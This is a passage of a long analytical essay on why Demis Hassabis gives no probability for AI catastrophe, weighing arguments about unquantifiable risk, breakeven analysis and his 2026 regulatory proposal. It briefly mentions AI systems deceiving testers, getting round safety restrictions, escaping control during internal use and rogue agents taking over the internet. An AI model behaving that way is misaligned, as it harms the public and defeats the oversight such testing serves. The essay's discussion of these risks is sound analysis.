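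A week later he told Axios that he had chosen such terms, which were "a little bit provocative", partly to get governments, economists and the public to prepare. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* he described Mythos, an Anthropic model whose abilities had surprised businesses and governments, as "a good warning shot across the bow". He warned of risks from systems that materially speed up their own development, and said all the leading laboratories were working towards them. He will use alarming language when he thinks it will help, so fear of alarming people cannot be the whole reason he gives no probability, although a number is likely to be repeated more widely than a metaphor and is harder to retract.

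At Stanford, in the same week as the conference, university president Jonathan Levin asked Hassabis about the public's negative view of AI but not about the probability of disaster. According to McDowell's transcript, Hassabis said the public was right to be concerned. He criticised some of his peers for being "way too certain" in their pronouncements, when "there's just huge uncertainty and that is worrying in itself". He argued that nothing is decided yet because so much depends on what people do in the next few years. He had said something similar in London in 2018. This argument gives him a reason to avoid a number besides the disagreement among experts, though forecasters regularly put odds on elections and wars, which also depend on choices that people have yet to make.

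He called himself a cautious optimist again, and said he was "very optimistic that we're going to get this right". But he also described a race between companies, with a second race between the United States and China on top of it, in which anyone who takes longer to make a system safe loses ground. Progress, he said, was running ahead of scientists' understanding of it. This matters because of the condition he had given Mallaby, that things would go well if there was time to do the work properly. The overall risk depends on how likely that condition is to hold:

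P(catastrophe) = P(time) × P(catastrophe given time) + P(no time) × P(catastrophe given no time)

As a hypothetical example, if the chance of catastrophe were 2% with enough time and 30% without it, an 80% chance of having enough time would make the overall risk 7.6%. If the chance of having enough time fell to 30%, the overall risk would rise to 21.6%. A person could truthfully say "it will go OK if we have the time" in both cases. Hassabis's steady optimism is therefore weak evidence that his estimate of the overall risk has stayed the same, especially as the race he described gives developers a reason to hurry.

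Hassabis spoke to Axios again in July 2026, as he published his essay on regulation. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he called current cyber risks "warning shots". He said that within 18 months those abilities, along with far graver biological and nuclear threats, could be present in open-source models that no government can control. He also expected danger from the big laboratories' own future models. This is the most specific warning he has given, with a deadline and named dangers. But it describes what models could make possible, and he did not say how likely anyone was to use them that way or how many people might die. Neither of the two Axios articles from 2026 gives a probability of extinction or of any other catastrophe.

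### The answers side by side

The table is in date order, except that the place of the Mallaby interviews is approximate.

| Date | Forum | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 (apparently) | Press remarks, TweakTown | "Many, many decades away" from anything to worry about |
| 2015 | BBC | "Valid concerns", to debate decades ahead |
| November 2015 | Public lecture, Bell | Science-fiction scenarios are many decades off |
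| March 2018 | Film screening, AFP | "There are risks" |
| July 2023 | Decoder | "I don't think it's likely" |
| October 2023 | The Guardian | Not in the "pessimistic" camp |
| February 2024 | Hard Fork | Non-zero; a probability is nonsense (paraphrase) |
| August 2024 | Google DeepMind podcast | "I'm in the middle" (listener's notes) |
| Undated, probably 2023 or 2024 | Mallaby's book | Non-zero, percentage unknown; "I suspect the risk is significant" |
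| April 2025 | TIME, Perrigo | "The risks are unknown", but "still significant risk" |
| July 2025 | Lex Fridman Podcast | "Definitely non-zero", "probably non-negligible" |
| December 2025 | Axios event, TeamDay | "Non-zero"; percentages are "nonsense" (summary) |
| May 2026 | Stanford, McDowell | "Huge uncertainty"; nobody asked for a figure |
| May 2026 | Axios | Mythos was a "warning shot"; no probability |
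| July 2026 | Axios | Cyber risks are "warning shots"; no probability |

His position has hardly changed since early 2024. When asked for a p(doom), he says that the risk is non-zero and that nobody can put a figure on it. He often cites the disagreement among leading scientists in support, and he usually ends on cautious optimism. He told Mallaby, Perrigo and Fridman, in nearly the same words, that the systems might turn out to be "way easier" to control than people expected. Anyone who faces the same question for years will settle on a stock answer, so the repetition is no sign of bad faith. But because of it, we learn little more about his beliefs from a dozen interviews than we would from two or three.

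His adjectives vary more, from "non-zero" to "non-negligible" and "significant", and up to "huge" for misuse. He told Perrigo in April 2025 that the risk was significant but said "non-zero" in December, so these words don't show his estimate rising over time. His choice of word seems to depend more on the question. When asked for a number, he tends to say "non-zero", the most cautious of these words. He used "significant" when talking more freely about how hard the problem is, and those remarks are probably the better guide to what he thinks. The clearest change over time is in how soon he expects trouble, from many decades in 2015 to 18 months for some of the threats he described in 2026.

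He gives no figure, range or upper limit in any of these answers. "I don't think it's likely" and "it's going to go OK" both suggest a probability below one half, but neither narrows it much further. His objection to false precision applies to an answer such as 7%, but much less to a range as wide as "somewhere between 1% and 30%". He may be unwilling to give even a range, but neither Fridman nor Perrigo asked for one. Fridman moved on to the sources of the danger, and Perrigo asked what kept Hassabis up at night.

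## The case that declining to give a number is accurate

Hassabis said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a figure would imply precision "that is not there". Other people have worked out the full argument for that conclusion. Nothing in the past resembles the arrival of a technology more capable than people, so nobody can calculate the odds from earlier cases, and there is no tested theory to derive them from. Experts have to rely on judgement, and their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The outcome also depends on what companies and governments decide to do. Anyone who gives a single figure is therefore claiming knowledge that nobody has.

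Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a detailed version of the argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology in July 2024. They think that forecasts of extinction from AI are currently no better than guesses and that governments should not act on them, though they do not object in principle to putting odds on unique events.

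### No past cases and no theory

Forecasters often estimate the chances of events that look unique by comparing them with similar events. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so, but Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, pointed out that one could look at failed negotiations, states that withdrew from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They concede that uniqueness is a matter of degree, so a poor comparison could support a very rough estimate, but they deny that such an estimate could justify a law.

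A good theory can make up for missing cases, as it does with asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can work out how often very large impacts should occur. With data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics, they can also estimate how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide. AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers have tried to predict how much computing power AGI will need by assuming that it must match the human brain, but even a correct answer would not show whether people could control AGI.

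### Disagreement that nobody can settle

Without data or theory, forecasters fall back on subjective probabilities, which vary enormously. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares them to a roomful of cardiologists who study the same scans and put the chance of heart failure anywhere from 0.1% to 99%. A patient would learn very little from any one of those estimates. Hassabis has applied the same reasoning to the dispute between Hinton and LeCun.

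Disagreement doesn't show that every estimate is wrong, since one of the cardiologists may have seen something the others missed. People usually decide whom to trust by checking track records, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this fails for very rare events. They imagine two forecasters. One always states the true probability of an event. The other does the same, except that she never goes below 1%, so she would give 1% for a danger whose real probability was one in a million, which is ten thousand times too high. But she is wrong only on events rarer than 1%, and standard scoring methods penalise her very little for it. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each forecaster would need to make about a hundred million forecasts before we could be 95% confident that the better one would come out ahead on the logarithmic score. On the Brier score, which uses squared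 errors, it would take about a trillion.

These totals are so large partly because the two forecasters are predicting different events. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out. About 100,000 questions would then be enough on the logarithmic score, roughly 1,000 of them about events with a probability below 1%. That is still far more than most people will ever answer, and skill at predicting other rare events might not carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that someone with an excellent record of predicting elections would not convince us that aliens were about to land.

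### An outcome that depends on choices

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of AI catastrophe can change the outcome, because people can respond by making AI safer. According to *What is "p(doom)"?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen complains that people in the industry treat the probability of doom as fixed, whatever they do.

A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explained why this is harder to deal with for AI than for other dangers. Astronomers can state the chance of an asteroid strike assuming nobody tries to deflect it. Climate scientists can estimate what will happen if countries carry on as usual, because cutting emissions is a fairly distinct activity. AI has no such baseline. There would be no danger if nobody built the technology, and companies that build it work on making it controllable anyway, since customers want products that follow instructions.

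The reader goes too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here. Someone could say that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if development continues as it is and 4% if governments slow it down. Those figures would be as hard to defend as any other, but they would not treat the future as fixed, and a government would want to know the difference between them. The dependence on choices is a better reason to reject a single unconditional number than to reject all numbers.

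### What happens to a number once someone states it

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that experts turn vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission at the time, called herself a techno-optimist because she put p(doom) at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for people whose figure was about a thousand times smaller.

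The journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) makes the same case more bluntly in *Stop trusting the extinction math*. She wrote it after Anthropic's head of alignment science said on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk calls such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign" that rests on the speaker's reputation, and she thinks averaging many of them only produces another baseless number. A few lines after quoting the post, she gives its deadline as 2030, about six years too early. If a careful critic can make that mistake, Hassabis has reason to expect that people repeating a number from him would soon drop his conditions and caveats.

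On this view, a warning is best given without a number. Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagree with the 2023 statement, but they call it "admirably blunt" because the signatories did not present their concern as if it were a calculation. If they are right, a person can consistently sign the statement and refuse to give a probability.

Lila Ibrahim, now Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Royle in August 2026 that she could only guess beyond "not zero", and put her caution down to being an engineer. She still thought it would be irresponsible not to talk about existential risk. When Royle brought up Musk's prediction that money won't matter in 2036, she said she didn't think anyone could really predict what the future would look like. Her refusal to give a number is more credible because she is just as doubtful about optimistic predictions. But she and Hassabis have worked together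 for years, so her answer adds little independent support to his.

### How far the argument reaches

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their conclusion to public policy. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could accept, and a guess doesn't qualify. But they allow that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. Hassabis ran a frontier lab for years, and a rough estimate could have helped him decide how much to spend on safety or when to hold back a model. Their argument therefore gives governments a reason to ignore any number he has, but it doesn't show that he has none or would have no use for one.

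Within days, the host of the podcast Doom Debates replied in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), accusing Kapoor and Narayanan of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning, which works with subjective probabilities. The reply misses their main point. They accept that anyone can hold such a probability, but ask why it should bind other people.

Aryeh Englander made a better objection in a comment on the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and had advised governments not to restrict AI development. Englander replied that uncertainty "cuts both ways". If nobody knows the risk, it might be high, and policies should hold up in that case too. They had also said that restrictions would probably increase the danger, and Englander asked how they could be confident of that when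 everything else was so uncertain.

Their answer to the first point is that people who want to limit others' freedom carry the burden of proof. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, still argues that precautionary restrictions need a stronger justification than measures against harms that have already occurred. They would rather see governments screen orders for synthetic DNA and help hospitals and power grids defend themselves against cyberattacks, which would be worth doing at almost any level of AI risk. But their rule about the burden of proof is a political principle, and people who share their view of the evidence can reject it. Hassabis also says that nobody can quantify the danger, yet he has proposed a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown.

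### Risk, uncertainty and the option of a range

Economists have argued for a century about whether some probabilities are unavailable. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Frank Knight (1921) divided probabilities into three kinds. People can calculate the chance of rolling a six from the shape of the die, and they can find the chance of a house fire from records of similar houses. But a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can only estimate the chance of success, because the situation is too unusual for records of similar cases to be useful. Knight called the first two kinds "risk" and the third "uncertainty". In his terms, the danger from AI is an uncertainty, although nearly everyone calls it a risk.

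Knight offers less support for declining to give a number than his reputation suggests. He insisted that the manufacturer estimates the odds, judges how far to trust that estimate, and then acts on it. He thought it made no practical difference to a single decision, taken on its own, whether the uncertainty could be measured. Under his distinction, an estimate of AI risk has weak foundations, but a thoughtful person may still have one.

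Some economists reject the distinction. Milton Friedman, following the statistician Leonard Savage, held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal what they expect. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein replies in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) that one could also infer probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, but that this doesn't make the dogs' information any better. He asks whether the chance of AI causing horrific harm within fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing. Savage may have been more cautious. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), he thought it "ridiculous" to apply his theory to problems whose possible outcomes nobody can fully list.

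The same paper separates uncertainty, where the probabilities cannot be known, from "ambiguity", where they are unknown but more information could reveal them. Hassabis seems to have ambiguity in mind, because he says research could define the risks more precisely, and he once hoped to have a better answer within five years. If so, he should be able to say what he has learned so far, even if very imprecisely.

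One way to do that is to state a range. Sunstein calls this "bounded uncertainty": someone might believe that the chance of a catastrophe is between 1% and 5% but have no idea where in that range it falls. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends the same for ordinary failures of AI systems. An evaluator could put the chance that a model gives false information at 25% to 50%, rather than at 40%. Readers should take that range as what the evaluator believes given the available knowledge.

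A range also avoids a problem with averages. If someone thinks the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%, the average is about 2.8%. Almost all of that comes from the highest value, even though half of the possibilities are at or below 0.1%. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, calculated a best estimate of 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AGI and, for this reason, warned readers against relying on it.

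People who defend giving no number can answer that the ends of a range need evidence too, and that nobody can justify a lower end of 1% over 0.1%. But people can widen a range until they are comfortable with it. Someone who gives a very wide range, such as 0.1% to 50%, claims hardly any precision but still rejects both the view that the danger is a fantasy and the view that it is nearly certain.

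### Whether a non-zero chance is enough

People who decline to give a number often add that they don't need one. Extinction is permanent, they argue, so any real chance of it justifies precautions. Governments have accepted something similar for the environment. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, they agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delay where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*).

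People can also make decisions without probabilities by using maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner in which one option will bring you either $100 or a bullet, and the other either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, the second is plainly better.

But a one-in-a-billion chance is also non-zero. Almost anything people do has some tiny chance of ending in disaster, including deciding not to build AI, since AI might have cured the next great plague. If every non-zero chance of extinction demanded precautions, people would have to both build AI and not build it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God.

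Maximin does not adequately defend the claim. Gardiner, following John Rawls, recommends it only where people care little about what they give up by playing safe. Hassabis cares a great deal, since he hopes AI will end disease and energy shortages. Gardiner also applies the rule only to "credible" threats, and Sunstein notes that anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already assigned it some probability. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* raises the same difficulty. Defenders of precaution who want to allow any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary benefits seem to need either a threshold below which they ignore such risks or a rule for ignoring small differences between them.

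Defenders can try to set the threshold by the quality of the evidence. They might call a threat credible if there is a plausible account of how it would happen, supported in part by experiments or past incidents. AI would then qualify and an invasion from space would not. This test is sensible and requires no percentage, but it does not measure how likely a threat is, and a well-understood threat can still be extremely improbable.

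A better approach is to work out how large the risk would have to be for a given precaution to be worthwhile. Sunstein recommends a method of this kind, breakeven analysis, for regulators who know only a range. The expected number of lives saved is again p × r × L, the probability of extinction times the share of it that a safety measure removes times the lives at stake. If the measure costs C and a government will spend v to save one life, it is worth its cost when p is above:

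p* = C / (v × r × L)

Suppose a research programme costs $10 billion and removes a hundredth of the risk, and the government will spend $5 million to save a life. With 8 billion lives at stake, the programme breaks even at a risk of p* = 1 in 40,000. A supporter of the programme has to believe the risk is higher than that, but can leave open whether it is 1% or 30%. If a slowdown in AI development cost $10 trillion and removed the same share of the risk, p* would be 2.5%.

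So defenders can give a lower bound without estimating the risk itself, though the bound is still a number. Hassabis may only need to call the risk "non-negligible" to argue for more research, but for a measure as expensive as the slowdown in this example, he would have to say whether he thinks the risk is above or below a few per cent.

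## The case that declining to give a number hides what matters

Hassabis's answer is open to objection even if nobody can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe. For years he has made decisions that depend on how large the danger is, and the people exposed to it can learn almost nothing from "non-zero" about how large he thinks it is.

### Decisions that depend on the odds

Suppose a homeowner can insure a £100,000 house against flooding for £200 a year. If she cares only about the money, the policy is worth buying when the yearly chance of losing the house is above 1 in 500. Even if nobody can know the odds, she has to decide, and if she doesn't buy the policy, she is acting as if she thought the chance was lower than that. The head of a frontier lab is in a similar position whenever he decides how many researchers should work on safety, or whether to hold back a model for another month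 of tests.

This argument is weaker than it seems. A lab's chief might skip the extra month because he thinks the danger is tiny, or because he thinks a month would make no difference. People are also inconsistent. A homeowner who refuses flood insurance may pay far too much to insure her phone, so Hassabis's decisions may not reflect one stable probability either. But he needs some idea of whether the danger is closer to one in ten thousand or one in three, because he should make very different decisions in the two cases.

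Masrani, in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, denies that choosing well requires weighing probabilities. He thinks people should propose possible actions, criticise each one, and take the one that best survives, with more rounds of criticism for important decisions. This method runs into trouble when every option faces a sound objection. If a lab releases a powerful model, the model might help someone build a weapon, but holding it back might delay a cure. To choose, the lab has to consider how likely each outcome is.

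### What a stated probability claims

Scott Alexander's blog post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) defends putting numbers on events that have no track record. Alexander imagines a team of experts who conclude that people are very unlikely to land on Mars by 2050. A space agency would want to know how unlikely, because "very unlikely" also describes reaching Pluto by then, or the Andromeda galaxy, which would take new physics. The team could invent more phrases and explain how they rank, but saying 5% would be simpler. "Unlikely" can mean a 5% chance or a 25% chance, and an agency might plan quite differently for each.

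Hassabis objects that a figure implies too much precision. Alexander tries to answer that objection with an example about coins. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. If you suspect a coin is biased but have no idea which way, your probability of heads is also 50%, although you know much less about the coin. The number describes how likely the speaker thinks each outcome is. It doesn't show how much the speaker knows, but anyone who wants to find that out can ask.

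In practice few people ask, and a bare figure can sound more scientific than it is, as Shendruk complains. A speaker can prevent some of this by giving a range and explaining what the outcome depends on. The former Google DeepMind scientist Alex Turner offered such an explanation in October 2026, when he put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three and told the same audience that "it depends on what we do next", according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*.

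Alexander accepts that people should treat probabilities about AI as more tentative than those about elections or Mars. But he argues that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. Most people find that far too high, and he takes their reaction as proof that they know something. They know, for example, that most technologies have not destroyed the world, and that AI seems more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. People can use a probability to state what they conclude from weighing such things.

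Alexander's argument doesn't depend on its starting figure of 50%, which is doubtful because someone equally ignorant could count three outcomes (extinction, survival without control of AI, and survival with it) and start at one third. The argument works as long as the speaker has some relevant knowledge, and Hassabis told Mallaby that decades of living with AI entitled him to a judgement.

Alexander's argument is weaker when he cites the success of professional forecasters such as the Samotsvety team. An oil trader would do well to use their numbers on political events, but Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt about whether such a record carries over to forecasts of extinction applies here too.

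### Three people who say "non-zero"

Suppose the heads of three AI companies are on a stage, and each says that the risk of extinction from AI is non-zero. The first means 0.01%, the second 1% and the third 30%. All three are telling the truth. The expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by the number of people alive, about 8.2 billion. This is an average over possible futures, since in any one future extinction either happens or doesn't.

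The last column of the table shows the most a government should pay for a measure that removes a hundredth of the risk, if it is willing to spend $5 million to save a life.

| What the speaker means | Expected deaths | Most worth paying to remove a hundredth of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 820,000 | $41 billion |
| 1% | 82 million | $4.1 trillion |
| 30% | 2.46 billion | $123 trillion |

All three speakers should support a $10 billion research programme that removes a hundredth of the risk. Only the second and third should support strict testing rules that achieve the same reduction but cost the economy $1 trillion, and only the third should support a slowdown that achieves it at a cost of $10 trillion. For the third speaker, even a year's output of the world economy would be a reasonable price, and it would be strange to go on building AGI without at least pressing for an international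 halt. A voter could not tell which of the three was speaking. If the second and third speakers had said "somewhere between 1% and 30%", the voter would still have been very unsure of the risk but could have ruled out the first speaker's view.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses similar arithmetic in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*. He writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. He must mean 0.1 percentage points. The speaker who puts the whole risk at 0.01% would have to disagree, because a risk that small cannot fall by 0.1 points.

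Gowers also says he had put off studying the subject, partly because he might come to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years. He wondered whether he could then look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk. Someone who says only that the risk is "non-zero" doesn't face that pressure, which gives people a reason to avoid forming an estimate. Nothing suggests that this is why Hassabis gives no number. Gowers is still too uncertain to argue for a particular position, and he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he didn't know how worried to be. He could support research without an estimate because it requires little sacrifice, but a slowdown requires too much to support without one.

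### What the head of a frontier lab knows

Alexander thinks that people with more information than most should share their conclusions, even though nobody is sure about extinction. As chief executive of Google DeepMind, Hassabis could see models before their release and ask his staff what had gone wrong in testing. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies grant outside evaluators access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. Where Hassabis can't publish the details of what he sees, a rough probability would be one way to tell the public what he has learned.

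He could reply that tests of current models reveal little about AGI, and that people would learn more from published test results than from a percentage. The second point is right where the results can be published. But he already summarises his judgement in statements such as "I suspect the risk is significant", which is less exact than a range.

Numbers also make it easier to notice when someone changes their mind. If Hassabis had said 5% in 2024 and 15% in 2026, people would have known that something had worried him in the meantime, and they could have asked what it was. People would have good reason to distrust any number he gave, since a low one might reassure regulators and a high one might advertise the power of his products. But the adjectives he uses instead deserve the same distrust, and they are harder to compare with what his company does.

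### The July 2026 essay

Hassabis had a chance to explain the danger at length in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, three weeks before he gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind. He wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away", compared it to the discovery of fire or electricity, and estimated its impact at "perhaps 10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed".

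He was much less exact about the dangers. He wrote that frontier models already cause problems for cybersecurity and that nuclear and biological threats "may soon emerge". Later, he wrote, people will need safeguards to keep control of AI systems that act more independently and improve themselves. He also expected "unknown issues" that would become clearer with time. He did not explain what would happen if people lost control, and he did not mention extinction or say how many people might die.

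Instead of giving a probability, Hassabis wrote that nobody knows for sure what will happen and that "even the experts disagree". He therefore concluded, much as he had on the Lex Fridman Podcast, that "cautious optimism" was the right strategy. He was confident that people could deal with the technical risks, "but only if we give ourselves the time and space" to do it properly, and he added that "we aren't doing that". This is a serious admission, because he had told Mallaby that things would go well if there was enough time. Readers would want to know how likely a disaster is if the race continues, and he gave no indication.

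Hassabis devotes most of the essay to a remedy. He wanted the United States to set up a standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the brokerage industry funds and the government supervises. Most of the money would probably come from AI companies, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. He told Axios that he wanted independent members to hold a majority and hoped the body would be working before the end of the year.

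The standards body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, whether American or foreign, open or closed. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, signs of deception, and attempts to get round safety restrictions. In time, they would write their own secret tests so companies could not train models to pass them.

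Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to tighten the rules if the situation became serious enough, including by coordinating a slowdown among the frontier labs "if deemed necessary". He did not say who would decide or what evidence would be enough, and whoever wrote the rule for triggering a slowdown would have to say how much risk is too much.

### What his critics thought he left out

Jack Clark of Anthropic welcomed the essay, and even some of its critics thought the plan was better than nothing. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, was glad that Hassabis had acknowledged the race and the disagreement among experts. But he was annoyed that Hassabis "glosses past" what the experts disagree about. Soares described the dispute as whether the chance of total catastrophe is about 5% or at least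 50%. Aaron Scher, who also wants a halt, said some experts put the chance of extinction at 5%, some at 40% and some at 90%.

If Soares and Scher are right, "even the experts disagree" greatly understates the situation. People usually take disagreement among experts to mean that a danger may not be real, but here the optimists would put the chance of extinction at 5%. That is 410 million expected deaths, a risk no government would knowingly allow in any other industry. But Soares and Scher leave out the experts who think the risk is far lower. Yann LeCun, whom Hassabis often has in mind when he talks about disagreement, considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios. Including LeCun widens the range of estimates, so readers learn even less from the phrase, but it also means that not all experts put the risk at 5% or more.

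The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused Hassabis of strategic avoidance, of deliberately not naming the real dangers, so that readers who didn't already know what he meant could easily think he was worried about jobs. This is partly unfair, because Hassabis does name biological and nuclear threats and loss of control, and he treats economic questions separately, as something to face even if the technical problems are solved. But he doesn't say how bad the result could be. That omission carried over into at least one news report. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) said the new body could coordinate a slowdown if "major risks" came to light, but did not describe any.

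The missing number also makes the plan harder to judge. The tests would take place shortly before a company releases a model, which suits a danger such as criminals using it for cyberattacks. But a company could lose control of a model earlier, while using it internally to build a more capable one. Eli Tyre, another critic, asked whether a company that never released such a model would escape the review, and nothing in the essay rules that out. Someone who put the chance of extinction from self-improving AI at 30% would hardly leave that question open, while someone who put it at 0.01% might reasonably start with the tests that are easiest to introduce.

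### The reply that he wrote to persuade

Hassabis's defenders can reply that he wrote the essay to win over the US government. He had spent months briefing the Trump administration, other lab leaders and European officials before he published it, and he told Axios that the administration's response was "very positive". The administration had favoured light regulation until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed it. In June the administration froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. Hassabis's plan for orderly testing offered officials a solution to a problem they already recognised, and talk of human extinction might have made it sound extreme.

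There is some evidence for this. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Bloomberg reported three days after the essay appeared that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA, though the months of private briefings may have had more influence than Hassabis's choice of words. *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees also addressed to the US government that month, warned that AI could advance beyond people's ability to control it and did not mention extinction either.

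In September several researchers spoke much more plainly. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). A former Google DeepMind employee then warned that AI could "kill all humans" (CNA, *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'*, 2026). President Trump was not persuaded and said that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen (Duster, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026).

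Others responded differently. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that members of Congress were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session so they could act on AI. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development and warning that rogue AI agents might take over the internet, perhaps within six months. Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed it that day, though Hassabis again did not say how likely a disaster was. Those who gave plain warnings therefore seem to have lost support in the White House and gained it elsewhere.

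Hassabis's more careful wording did not get his plan adopted either. By late September a draft executive order had stalled because too few people in the administration supported it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own standards body without government oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which cites The Information. This does not show whether the researchers' warnings hurt the order or it would have failed anyway.

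Hassabis is not known to have given this explanation. If it is correct, he chose his words for their effect on officials, so the fact that the essay doesn't mention extinction is no evidence that he thinks it unlikely. It also weakens the claim that he gives no number only because nobody knows enough, since someone willing to leave out the worst outcome to keep political support might leave out an estimate for the same reason. Officials could look up the 2023 statement and find his name on it, but people who read only the essay would not learn that he had ranked extinction from AI with nuclear war.

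The explanation doesn't show that he has a number to hide, since a person can avoid the word "extinction" for tactical reasons and still have no estimate of how likely extinction is. It also fits the essay better than it fits his earlier interviews, because he was already calling such probabilities nonsense in February 2024, more than two years before he asked Washington to adopt this plan.

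## The case that the signatures carry little information

There are three arguments that Hassabis gave up almost nothing by signing the 2023 statement. The organisers trimmed the text until hundreds of people could accept it, so each signature shows only the little that all of them believed. Talk of extinction can also help AI companies, which gives their leaders a reason to sign regardless of what they believe. And nobody who signed promised to do anything. If Hassabis did give up so little, his refusal to estimate the risk needs no special explanation.

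### What a shared sentence can reveal

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a signature can tell us. For any two views A and B that a signatory might hold:

odds of A against B after he signs = odds before × P(signs if A) / P(signs if B)

Suppose the head of an AI lab is equally likely to put the risk of extinction at one in a million, 1% or 30%, and that 10% of lab heads with the lowest estimate would sign, compared with 80% of those at 1% and 90% of those at 30%. These figures are invented, but they are plausible for a statement that commits its signers to so little. If he signs, the chance that he holds the lowest estimate falls from 33% to about 6%, and the chances of the other two rise to 44% and 50%. We can then be fairly sure that he doesn't consider the risk negligible, but his signature barely helps us tell whether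 he puts it at 1% or 30%.

The signatures would have carried more information if the Center for AI Safety had asked people to affirm that the chance of extinction from AI was at least 10%. Fewer people would have signed, and those who did would have partly answered the question interviewers now ask, which is how likely they think extinction is.

The short text doesn't make Hassabis's signature worthless, though, since he could have stayed away, as LeCun did.

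### Warnings that suit the companies

Critics of the 2023 statement suspected that the executives who signed it had something to gain. A chief executive who warns that his company's technology might end humanity also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which may appeal to investors and customers. He may also hope to influence any resulting regulation. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in ‘risk of extinction’* described objections that Altman's proposal to license AI developers could give a few companies "a de facto monopoly". It also cited an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center, a journalism research centre, which found that the media paid too much attention to "hyped-up existential risks" and too little to harms such as inequality.

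Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called it "without precedent" for entrepreneurs to warn the public that their own technology could wipe out the human race. She added, "Yet they continue to work on it because of competitive pressures." Her first remark counts against the marketing theory. Tobacco and oil companies spent decades playing down the dangers of their products, presumably because they thought admitting them would hurt business. Her second remark is harder for the executives to answer, since people who believe their work might kill everyone would usually stop doing it.

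The marketing theory also can't explain why Hinton and Bengio signed the same statement as the chief executives. Hinton had just left Google so he could talk about AI's dangers without considering the company's interests, and Bengio worked at a university.

But critics need only show that Hassabis might have signed even if he thought the risk was tiny, which doesn't require proving that he was insincere. In the example above, suppose that commercial motives raise the share of lab heads with the lowest estimate who sign from 10% to 60%. A signature then changes the chances of the three estimates only slightly, from 33% each to 26%, 35% and 39%. The value of his signature as evidence therefore depends on whether he worried about AI when he had less to gain from saying so.

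### Concern before there was a product

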